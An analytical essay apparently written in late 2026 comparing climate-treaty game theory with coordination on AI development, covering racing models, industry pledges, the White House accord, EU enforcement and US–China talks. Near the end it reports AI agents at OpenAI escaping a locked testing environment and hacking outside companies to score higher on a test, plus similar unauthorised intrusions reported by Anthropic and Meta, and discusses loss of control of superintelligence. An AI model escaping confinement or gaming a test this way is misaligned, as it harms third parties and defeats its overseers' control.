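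The carbon price committees cut emissions by about 20 per cent on average between 2030 and 2050, compared with 5 per cent for the pledge committees. With only six conferences, that gap could be due to chance. For 2050 alone, the cuts were roughly 50 per cent and 18 per cent, a statistically significant difference. More surprisingly, 93 per cent of delegates supported the carbon price deals, while only 80 per cent supported the pledge deals. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered their votes in return for a lower price, and the others usually accepted. Both kinds of committee let emissions rise until 2030.

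The instructions gave the students a good deal of help. They told the carbon price committees that countries had already agreed to a uniform price, that it would bind all who voted for it, and that a border tax would deter leakage. They also left the question of money for poor countries to another conference. Real negotiators have never settled those points. The experiment is decent evidence that one price is easier to raise than ten pledges once countries have accepted the principle, but it provides little evidence about how to get them to accept it.

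### How much was the treaty, and how much the problem?

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in fridges and air conditioners, have been under both kinds of treaty. They do not harm the ozone layer, but many trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Kyoto covered them with little success. Its Clean Development Mechanism paid factories in China and India with carbon credits to destroy a waste HFC, and some seem to have produced more of it to earn the credits.

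In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut their use by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. Developing countries got later deadlines and money from the existing fund, and limits on trade with countries that have not joined begin in 2033. China and India joined in 2021. The US Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 against a Kyoto-style treaty, approved the HFC agreement by 69 to 27 in 2022. Scientists expect it to prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

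The same governments could control a greenhouse gas when they used a better treaty. But HFCs account for only about 2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and American manufacturers supported the deal because they had substitutes to sell. The deal shows that treaty design matters where the economics are already favourable, which is also the fairest reading of the original ozone treaty.

A better-designed treaty in 1997 would probably have made worthwhile but limited progress on coal, oil and gas. Nordhaus's simulations suggest that modest tariffs could have supported a carbon price of $25 to $50 across most of the world economy. That would have been a large improvement on Kyoto, whose penalties any country could escape by leaving, but it would not have ended fossil fuel use while the alternatives were still expensive. The difficulty of the problem therefore seems to explain most of the failure,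 though the treaties' design explains a substantial part.

The treaty terms governments would accept also depended on how they expected to fare under them. Governments accepted trade limits on CFCs because most expected to be members and to gain from the treaty. At Kyoto, many expected to struggle with their targets, so they had little reason to write a penalty they might face themselves.

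## Does AI risk have the same structure as climate change?

A better treaty would have helped the climate only to a limited extent, because the problem itself was hard. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to pose a harder problem. They fear that somebody will build a *superintelligence*, a system far better than people at almost every mental task, and lose control of it, which could mean human extinction. Safety from this would be a public good, like a stable climate. But far fewer parties would have to cooperate, and one that defected might gain much more than cheap energy. Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mainly on how dangerous the developers think AI is.

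### Seven features compared

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | For AI, cooperation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | Dozens of countries | A few companies and perhaps two governments | Easier |
| Harm to whoever causes it | A small share of the damage | In the worst case, everything it has | Easier |
| Speed | Decades | Possibly years | Easier in some ways, harder in others |
| Damage visible before disaster | A good deal | Possibly little | Harder |
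| Verification | Fuel use is fairly easy to count | Chips are easy to count, software is not | Harder |
| Substitutes | Increasingly cheap | Safer AI, for some purposes | Hard to say |
| Prize for defecting | Lower costs | Possibly lasting dominance | Much harder |

The clearest advantage AI has over climate change for coordination is the small number of actors. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) predicts that only a state with leading AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build a superintelligence first. That means the United States with its allies, and possibly China. In Barrett's model, a stable treaty can have at most three members, which is far too few among 190 countries but may be enough if only two or three matter. In a two-country version of the model, each country gets a payoff of 1.5 by acting alone and 2 inside a treaty, and a country that left would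 fall back to 1.5. However, the model leaves out any benefit from being first, and more countries could join the race as computing gets cheaper.

A developer that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else, and its own restraint might lower the risk noticeably, whereas Canada could barely lower the risk of a polar tipping point even if it stopped emitting altogether. This incentive for restraint is weaker for smaller disasters. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a faulty system could hurt many people who neither made nor bought it, and that a company can pay compensation only up to what it owns.

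The speed of AI development makes the danger harder to ignore, because people discount a loss five years away far less than one 50 years away. But negotiators would also have far less time than they have had for climate change.

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives more weight to the lack of warnings. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The post argues that climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a stag hunt as countries deal with each other repeatedly, see the damage and gain less from polluting. It argues that a race to AGI might have only one decisive round, that the leader's advantage would not shrink with use, and that neither side could easily see the other's progress or safety failures. The post is too hopeful about climate change. In Milinski and Innocenti's experiment,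 groups that suffered losses along the way reached their target no more often than the others. Its argument about AI is more convincing, at least if the race really has an end point.

Verification is difficult because inspectors need to see enough to trust a rival without learning its military secrets, a point Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Citing related research, they add that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the economy doesn't depend on the technology. They concede that AI in general fails on both counts, but think a superintelligence project would do better because no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. This seems optimistic. A company would probably develop a superintelligence from the general-purpose models it already sells, on the same kinds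 of chips, and inspectors might struggle to separate that project from the company's commercial work.

Solar panels let a country give up coal and keep its electricity. Katzke and Futerman suggest that several narrow AI systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might bring economic benefits similar to those of a general system. Narrow systems could satisfy a drug company, but a government seeking military dominance would have no such substitute.

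The prize for defecting is the main reason to see AI as closer to Bostrom's type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors can each devastate civilisation, than to global warming. The size of that prize is uncertain. Askell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company OpenAI, note that late entrants to a market often do better than the first company, partly because they can use its research. The race may also have no end, so a developer that slowed down for a year could still catch up.

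### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5 from safe, gradual progress. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 5. But racing can also cause a disaster in which each loses L. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both do. A's expected result comes first in the table.

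| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −0.2L, 10 − 0.2L |
| **A races** | 10 − 0.2L, −0.2L | 5 − 0.3L, 5 − 0.3L |

If B holds back, A does better by racing when 10 − 0.2L is more than 5, or L is below 25. If B races, A does better by racing too when 5 − 0.3L is more than −0.2L, or L is below 50. So there are three possible games, depending on whether L is below 25, between 25 and 50, or above 50.

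| Cost of disaster, L | Both hold back | A races alone | B races alone | Both race | The game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | −8 | −7 | Stag hunt |
| 60 | 5 | −2 | −12 | −13 | Holding back is always best |

The figures are A's payoffs. When L is 10, A does better by racing whatever B does, so both race and get 2 each instead of 5. When L is 40, A does best by matching B, which makes the game a stag hunt. When L is 60, A should hold back even if B races, because a second racer would add 10 percentage points to the risk. If one racer were as dangerous as two, A would gain nothing by holding back once B was racing, and the game would remain a stag hunt however bad the disaster.

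In a stag hunt, A also has to consider how likely B is to hold back. A gains 0.2L − 5 by holding back if B does the same, and loses 5 − 0.1L if B races. Holding back is therefore the better bet if the probability that B holds back is more than

50/L − 1

which is two thirds when L is 30 and one quarter when L is 40. The worse the disaster, the less the two need to trust each other.

The rules and prizes are the same in all these cases, so the game the developers are playing depends on what they believe about the disaster. Their beliefs about its probability matter as much as their beliefs about its severity. Suppose both agree that L is 40, but B thinks the chances of disaster are half as high as A does, 10 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two. By B's estimate, racing alone is worth 6, which beats the 5 from mutual restraint, and if A races, B expects −1 from racing and −4 from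 holding back. So B races whatever A does. A would have held back if B did, but it knows B will race, so it races too.

One sceptic, B, is enough to prevent cooperation in the stag hunt, even though B would also have preferred mutual restraint. Evidence that convinced B of the danger would solve the problem, and so would a fine of slightly more than 1 for racing. In the climate games, by contrast, better information about how bad the damage is usually doesn't remove a country's reason to free ride.

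### Safety as a public good

Safety research is probably the closest match to the climate problem. If one company pays for a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI and publishes it, its rivals benefit without paying. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes this as ordinary free riding. The group, based largely at Oxford and including researchers from China, compares it with the continued use of fossil fuels despite the harm they do to others.

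Blomquist and colleagues also see a possible solution that Olson described, in which one member of a group gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. A great power might pay for safety standards out of self-interest, and everybody else would benefit. This is more plausible for AI than for the climate, because safety research costs much less than replacing the world's power stations. But some safety work also makes AI more capable, so a government may hesitate to share it with a rival. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately could make the race worse.

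The public-good account fits the AI race less well. A country that free rides on the climate wants others to cut emissions, and its refusal to join them leaves them only slightly worse off. In the racing game, a developer that races while its rival holds back also takes the rival's market share or security. This makes racing more tempting than if it only saved the developer the cost of contributing, and it gives each developer more reason to fear being the only one to hold back.

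Some AI problems involve very little conflict. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes cases where individual and collective interests diverge, as in a dangerous race, from cases where they converge, as when companies need a common technical platform. Nobody gains by breaking a standard that everyone else uses, so success in setting such standards would be weak evidence that developers could agree to slow down.

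### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) is the most pessimistic of the formal comparisons. It finds that climate change and AI both meet all five of its conditions for a "structural tragedy": several actors decide separately, their choices harm each other, defecting is best for each whatever the others do, all would be better off cooperating, and nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

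Dasdan compares their difficulty by rating each of the five conditions at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, multiplying the ratings and taking the fifth root. Climate change scores 1,000. AI that could transform the world scores 3,981, because he gives it the highest rating for the temptation to defect, the size of the collective loss and the difficulty of enforcement. He puts the competition over current AI at about 1,000, although the score calculated from his ratings is nearly 1,600.

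Dasdan acknowledges that the index is a rough guide. He also describes the gap between transformative AI and climate change as orders of magnitude, although 3,981 is only about four times 1,000. More seriously, a worse disaster raises the score, even though in the racing game it makes restraint easier, because each developer has more to lose by racing.

Dasdan also assumes a prisoner's dilemma. His third condition rules out a stag hunt by definition, and his proof shows that without this condition, mutual restraint could be an equilibrium. He counts bank runs among the cases that meet the condition, but a depositor has no reason to withdraw if everyone else leaves their money in. A bank run is the bad equilibrium of a coordination game, so his method does not reliably distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

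Dasdan's points about enforcement are harder to answer. People can copy software instantly, and a developer may be able to hide what it is training or how capable the result is. If a government believed it could never catch up after falling behind, it might race merely because it suspected its rival of doing the same. His historical evidence is weaker. He cites the war in Ukraine, where Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But those countries were already fighting, and a drone does not threaten to destroy the side that launches it.

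### When self-interest favours restraint

That last difference is central to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Grace, who studies the future of AI, starts with an ordinary arms race in which a player loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other by building alone. She then supposes that building by either player destroys everything, and finally that it has a 50% chance of doing so.

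| One player's result | Neither builds | This player alone builds | The other alone builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building is certain to destroy everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building has a 50% chance of doing so | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the first game, building is always best. In the second, neither player should build, even if the other does. The third is a stag hunt, which by the same arithmetic occurs when the risk is between 45 and 90 per cent.

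Those are very high risks, but they come from counting the end of the world as no worse than losing to a rival. A philosophy teacher changes this in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from 2026. Suppose winning is worth W, disaster costs D, and the chance of disaster is p whether one side builds or both do. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if

(1 − p)W > pD

If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster, p, passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

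That does not prove that either is in a stag hunt, because the answer depends on how much they value winning. One reader of the post objected that a leader might expect a successful superintelligence to cure ageing, so winning quickly could mean escaping death. A leader who believed that would accept a much higher risk than most of the public would. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes a similar point about the usual case against a pause, which it argues depends on an unstated assumption about how bad losing control would be.

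Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of racing say that a superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other army. If so, a rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The system would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And whoever did control it could overpower their own country's courts and parliament. On these assumptions, states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only because they expect others to.

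A government's decision to build superintelligence can depend on how likely it thinks a rival is to build one. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard extinction and Chinese dominance as equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse that decision. But a government that expected AI to bring large economic gains and little danger would see no reason to stop, even with inspections.

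Grace also doubts that a developer should race merely because its rival does, and writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". In one of her models, the rival is racing as fast as it can, and an AI built without enough safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The developer's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though it would then have no chance of finishing first. Half of its safety work also protects the rival's system, and losing to a safe rival is better than winning with an unsafe AI. Different assumptions favour racing, and Grace does not claim much for the model beyond showing that the answer isn't obvious.

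If the danger were obvious enough, restraint would hardly need coordination. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. She also lists valuable technologies that countries have held back without a global authority, such as human cloning. The comparison is useful but limited, because human cloning would not have given one country military power over the rest.

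### When two firms can watch each other

Real developers can adjust their speed as they go. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady but slower speed. Once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

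In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 40 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 20 per cent, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. If both firms race, their profits then grow about 10 percentage points a year faster than if both keep pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster is less than about 10 per cent a year, both firms prefer the faster growth, so they cannot sustain pacing.

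A firm in the lead that slows down alone gives up more, about 20 points a year, because its rival keeps cutting into its profits. So between 10 and 20 per cent there are two equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and a firm will pace only if it expects the other to. Above 20 per cent, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing at all times does not. The general cut-offs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. If safety research moved three quarters as fast as the firms, the cut-offs would fall to 5 and 10 per cent. Faster safety research therefore makes cooperation easier, because pacing costs less growth.

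These risks are far higher than most people would tolerate because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. Firms that also counted the lives at stake would slow down sooner. Self-interested companies would therefore take more risk than is good for the public, even if they cooperated perfectly with each other.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, the rival can race unnoticed and build up a lead. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 per cent, firms that face a risk of 15 per cent a year can keep pacing as long as they would detect a rival's racing within about three years. At a risk of 11 per cent, they would have to detect it within about six months. Letting outside evaluators watch work inside a company would speed up detection.

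Fudenberg and Koh are cautious about applying the results to governments, though they think the results may also describe competition between the United States and China. The model also leaves out the possibility that a third company could undermine an agreement between two.

### What would make developers trust each other

Askell and colleagues model a developer's decision to cooperate as depending on how much it trusts its rival and what it gains or loses in each of four outcomes, as in the table for A and B. Cooperation becomes more likely if developers trust each other more, gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by being the only one to hold back, gain less by racing while others hold back, or lose more if everybody races.

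Small changes can matter a lot near the dividing line. When L is 30, A holds back only if it thinks B is more than two thirds likely to do the same. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 5 to 6 would lower that threshold to one half. A fine of 1 for racing would instead lower it to one third. Either measure also makes B more willing to hold back, which gives A more reason to trust B. Distrust can spread in the same way, and Askell and colleagues expect it to be worst between developers that are nearly level.

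They argue that drug companies, which also gain by being first, don't compete to sell the least tested medicine because regulators, courts and customers punish unsafe products. AI companies face weaker pressure because customers, and often regulators, can't easily judge how safe a system is. Fines and lawsuits would also do little to deter a company that expected either to get rich or to die in a catastrophe that left nobody to enforce them.

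### An unknown danger line

Barrett and Dannenberg's students cooperated when they knew the threshold for catastrophe and failed to cooperate when they did not. AI developers do not know the threshold, and they lack even the odds for each possible threshold, which the students had. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that scientists do not agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, let alone on which system would cause it.

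Suppose a developer gains 0.5 from each step ahead of a rival and would lose 40 by crossing the danger line. If it knew that the next step crossed the line, it would stop. But if the line is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 steps, the next one carries a 1 per cent risk and an expected loss of 0.4, so the developer takes it. After 20 safe steps, the line must lie among the remaining 80, so the expected loss from the next step rises to 0.5 and the developer no longer gains by taking it. By then it has exposed itself and everyone else to a one in five chance of disaster. If it had known from the start that the line lay within 80 steps, it would not have gained by taking even the first.

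This also weakens Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result, because firms in their model always know how far ahead of safety they are. Real developers could each believe they were still on the safe side. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be probably matters less, as it did for the students.

However, the climate result only partly applies to AI. Uncertainty did much less harm in Hurlstone and colleagues' game, where every contribution improved the odds. Slowing AI down may help in a similar way, since each extra month gives safety researchers more time even if nobody knows how many months they need.

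### Who would lose from restraint?

In AI, the closest equivalents to the coal companies and miners who fought climate laws are the companies that build the most advanced systems and their investors, chip suppliers and data-centre owners. Much of what they own is valuable because people expect AI to keep improving. Military planners who want to stay ahead of a rival are also likely opponents, and they have the advantage of working inside government.

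The people who would benefit from a lower risk of AI disaster are scattered. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly, according to the post on the prisoner's dilemma. By Olson's logic, few of the 63 per cent will spend much time lobbying for a slightly lower risk, but a company with billions invested in a data centre will certainly lobby parliament.

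But AI companies don't all have the same interest. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. A rule that let those firms keep selling their existing models but made it harder for newcomers to catch up could leave them better off. They would then resemble DuPont, which could expect to sell the replacements for CFCs. A permanent ban on more capable systems would put them in the position of a coal company whose mines have to close. So when the head of an AI company supports slowing down, it matters a lot which kind of limit they mean.

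Some people also have a concentrated interest in restraining AI. Workers whose jobs it could replace have as much reason to fight it as a hotel owner whose beach is disappearing has to fight climate change. They could give a safety campaign the supporters it lacks, but their aims are different. A union might drop its opposition in return for retraining or compensation, which would leave the technology just as dangerous.

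Dividing the gains between countries could be just as awkward. A freeze would leave the leader ahead, and a country behind it might object much as India objects to rich countries' demands over coal. Suppose mutual restraint gives the leader 7 and the other country 3, instead of 5 each. When L is 30, the country behind would get 4 by racing alone, so it would refuse this split even though it would have accepted an equal one. The leader could solve this by handing over slightly more than 1, perhaps as access to its AI, and would still come out ahead.

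## What have attempts to coordinate on AI shown so far?

AI companies and governments have made some attempts to cooperate, which give us a little real evidence to compare with the models. In May 2024, 16 companies made promises in Seoul that work much like national pledges under the Paris Agreement. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies supported slowing the whole industry. No government has yet set a binding limit on how fast its own companies may develop AI.

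### The Seoul pledges

The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit at which the companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier* AI means the most capable models of the day. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as China's Zhipu.ai (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). More companies joined later (the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

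Each company decides for itself which risks are too high. One company's framework might rule out any model that would help a beginner make a biological weapon, while another's rules out only a model that could guide the beginner through every step. If both companies built a model that would help but couldn't guide the beginner through every step, the first would have to withhold it, while the second could sell it without breaking its commitments.

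The commitments did not create an inspector or a common reporting format. Under the Paris Agreement, outside experts at least check whether a country's figures follow the rules. An AI company that breaks its promise risks little beyond bad publicity, and it can also rewrite the promise. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

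Counts of companies that kept their promises cover only the easiest promise, to publish a framework. Longterm Wiki's *Seoul AI Safety Summit Declaration* reports that 12 of 16 companies had done so by December 2024. That is probably too high, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs only in February 2025, days before the deadline. This timing suggests that the pledge had some effect. It is much harder to tell from outside whether companies have kept the more important promise to hold back dangerous systems, because that depends on each company's own tests and threshold.

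Governments at Seoul tried to deal with this problem by agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and to have proposals ready for the next summit in Paris (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). But the Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had welcomed the Seoul pledges but said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them (Tech Monitor).

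### Companies that want a speed limit

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

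A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not specify when anyone should use them. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly conditional terms, saying that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

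The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is a stag hunt if the developers would really slow down when their rivals did.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes his plan in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while still restricting China's supply of chips. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

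In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit the speed of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

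According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. That is between a sixth and a quarter of what it would like the law to require of everyone, as one would expect from a company that sees the danger but has competitors.

Outside evaluators have made more progress. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November, but it can ask them to remove confidential information and delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Such evaluators could catch a secret race early, but only in companies that volunteer to let them in.

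### Washington's answer

Republican leaders mostly told the companies to restrain themselves. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since the companies were the ones at the frontier.

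Sacks was right that a company that really believes it is building something catastrophic can stop without anyone's permission. But the companies argued that one firm's restraint would mainly help its rivals. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law. Saunders writes that Congress had already drafted an antitrust bill that the AI companies wanted, but that the House was about to vote on a bill about electricity costs instead.

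On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

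The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord improves on Seoul by asking for an independent auditor, but companies still choose their own thresholds and face no consequences for ignoring the auditor.

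*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf, who wants tighter regulation, is also uneasy about letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

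The charge fits the plan's audits and risk assessments better than its speed limit. Audits and assessments cost a large company relatively little and could burden a new one, whereas the speed limit would hold back whichever company had the strongest model. A rival three months behind could use a 90-day wait to catch up, as long as it had not yet reached the point where it had to wait too.

A federal AI law is only slightly more likely than before. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that members of the new Congress want strong AI rules but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we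 oppose any form of robust regulation".

### What governments can require

Most international efforts on AI bring people together or collect information. The main exception is EU law, which binds any company that wants to sell its models in the EU.

| Effort | What it can require | What it cannot require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk controls for the most capable models sold in the EU, and access for officials to evaluate them | A slower pace of development worldwide |
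| American testing before release | Nothing, since companies choose to take part | That a company delay a dangerous model |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing by law, though both governments have promised to talk and to report incidents | Inspections or limits on either country's AI |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Reports and meetings | That any government act on them |
| AI summits | Nothing | That signatories keep their promises |

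Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company can avoid the law only by giving up its European customers, so the law is much more like the ozone treaty's trade limits than Kyoto's penalties.

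The first test of the law may come soon. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside systems. But those agents broke out during tests, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, Europe can use its powers only once a model goes on sale, which could be too late for the dangers that worry Amodei most.

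Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). The centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see the models' full capabilities (NIST). This is more cooperation than most voluntary schemes achieve. However, the White House has kept its framework for vetting models secret, and companies can choose whether to take part (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

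The United States and China have moved faster on AI than many people expected, though not very far. A 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended limiting new talks to modest exchanges of technical practice. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they added a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

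The United States and China have left most of the details of their AI talks open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also use different names for the talks. According to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said that both had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls the talks the "AI Dialogue".

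At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such exchanges could help both countries without requiring much trust between them.

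*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither country has promised to slow its AI development or to let the other inspect its data centres.

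In 2025, governments at the United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue where governments discuss the technology. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI, much as the IPCC does for the climate. The United States voted against appointing them in February 2026. The panel may help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, but it has no power over any company or country.

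The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 has also continued, most recently in New Delhi in February 2026. Unlike the climate conferences, these summits are not held under a treaty, so no single country can block a text, and none is obliged to return.

### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that governments may agree on global rules only after an AI disaster. In their view, the United States has no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would expose its companies' models and training methods. Better summits would not remove either obstacle.

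A crisis might make it easier to reach an agreement on AI. Governments would have less time to stall, opponents would find it harder to block a deal, and doing nothing would look worse than a compromise. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to international nuclear safety rules, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. They warn that rules written in a hurry are often bad, and recommend drafting treaties in advance and giving national AI institutes the authority to act in an emergency.

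The events of 2026 provide a small test of coordination. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta reported one incident. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, employees had published their letter, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, and the six companies had signed an accord that covers unintended hacking. The European investigations may follow, but there has been no treaty.

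This is only weak evidence against Chatham House's claim, because the incidents did limited damage. It is also only weak evidence for the claim, because Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk two months before OpenAI's disclosure.

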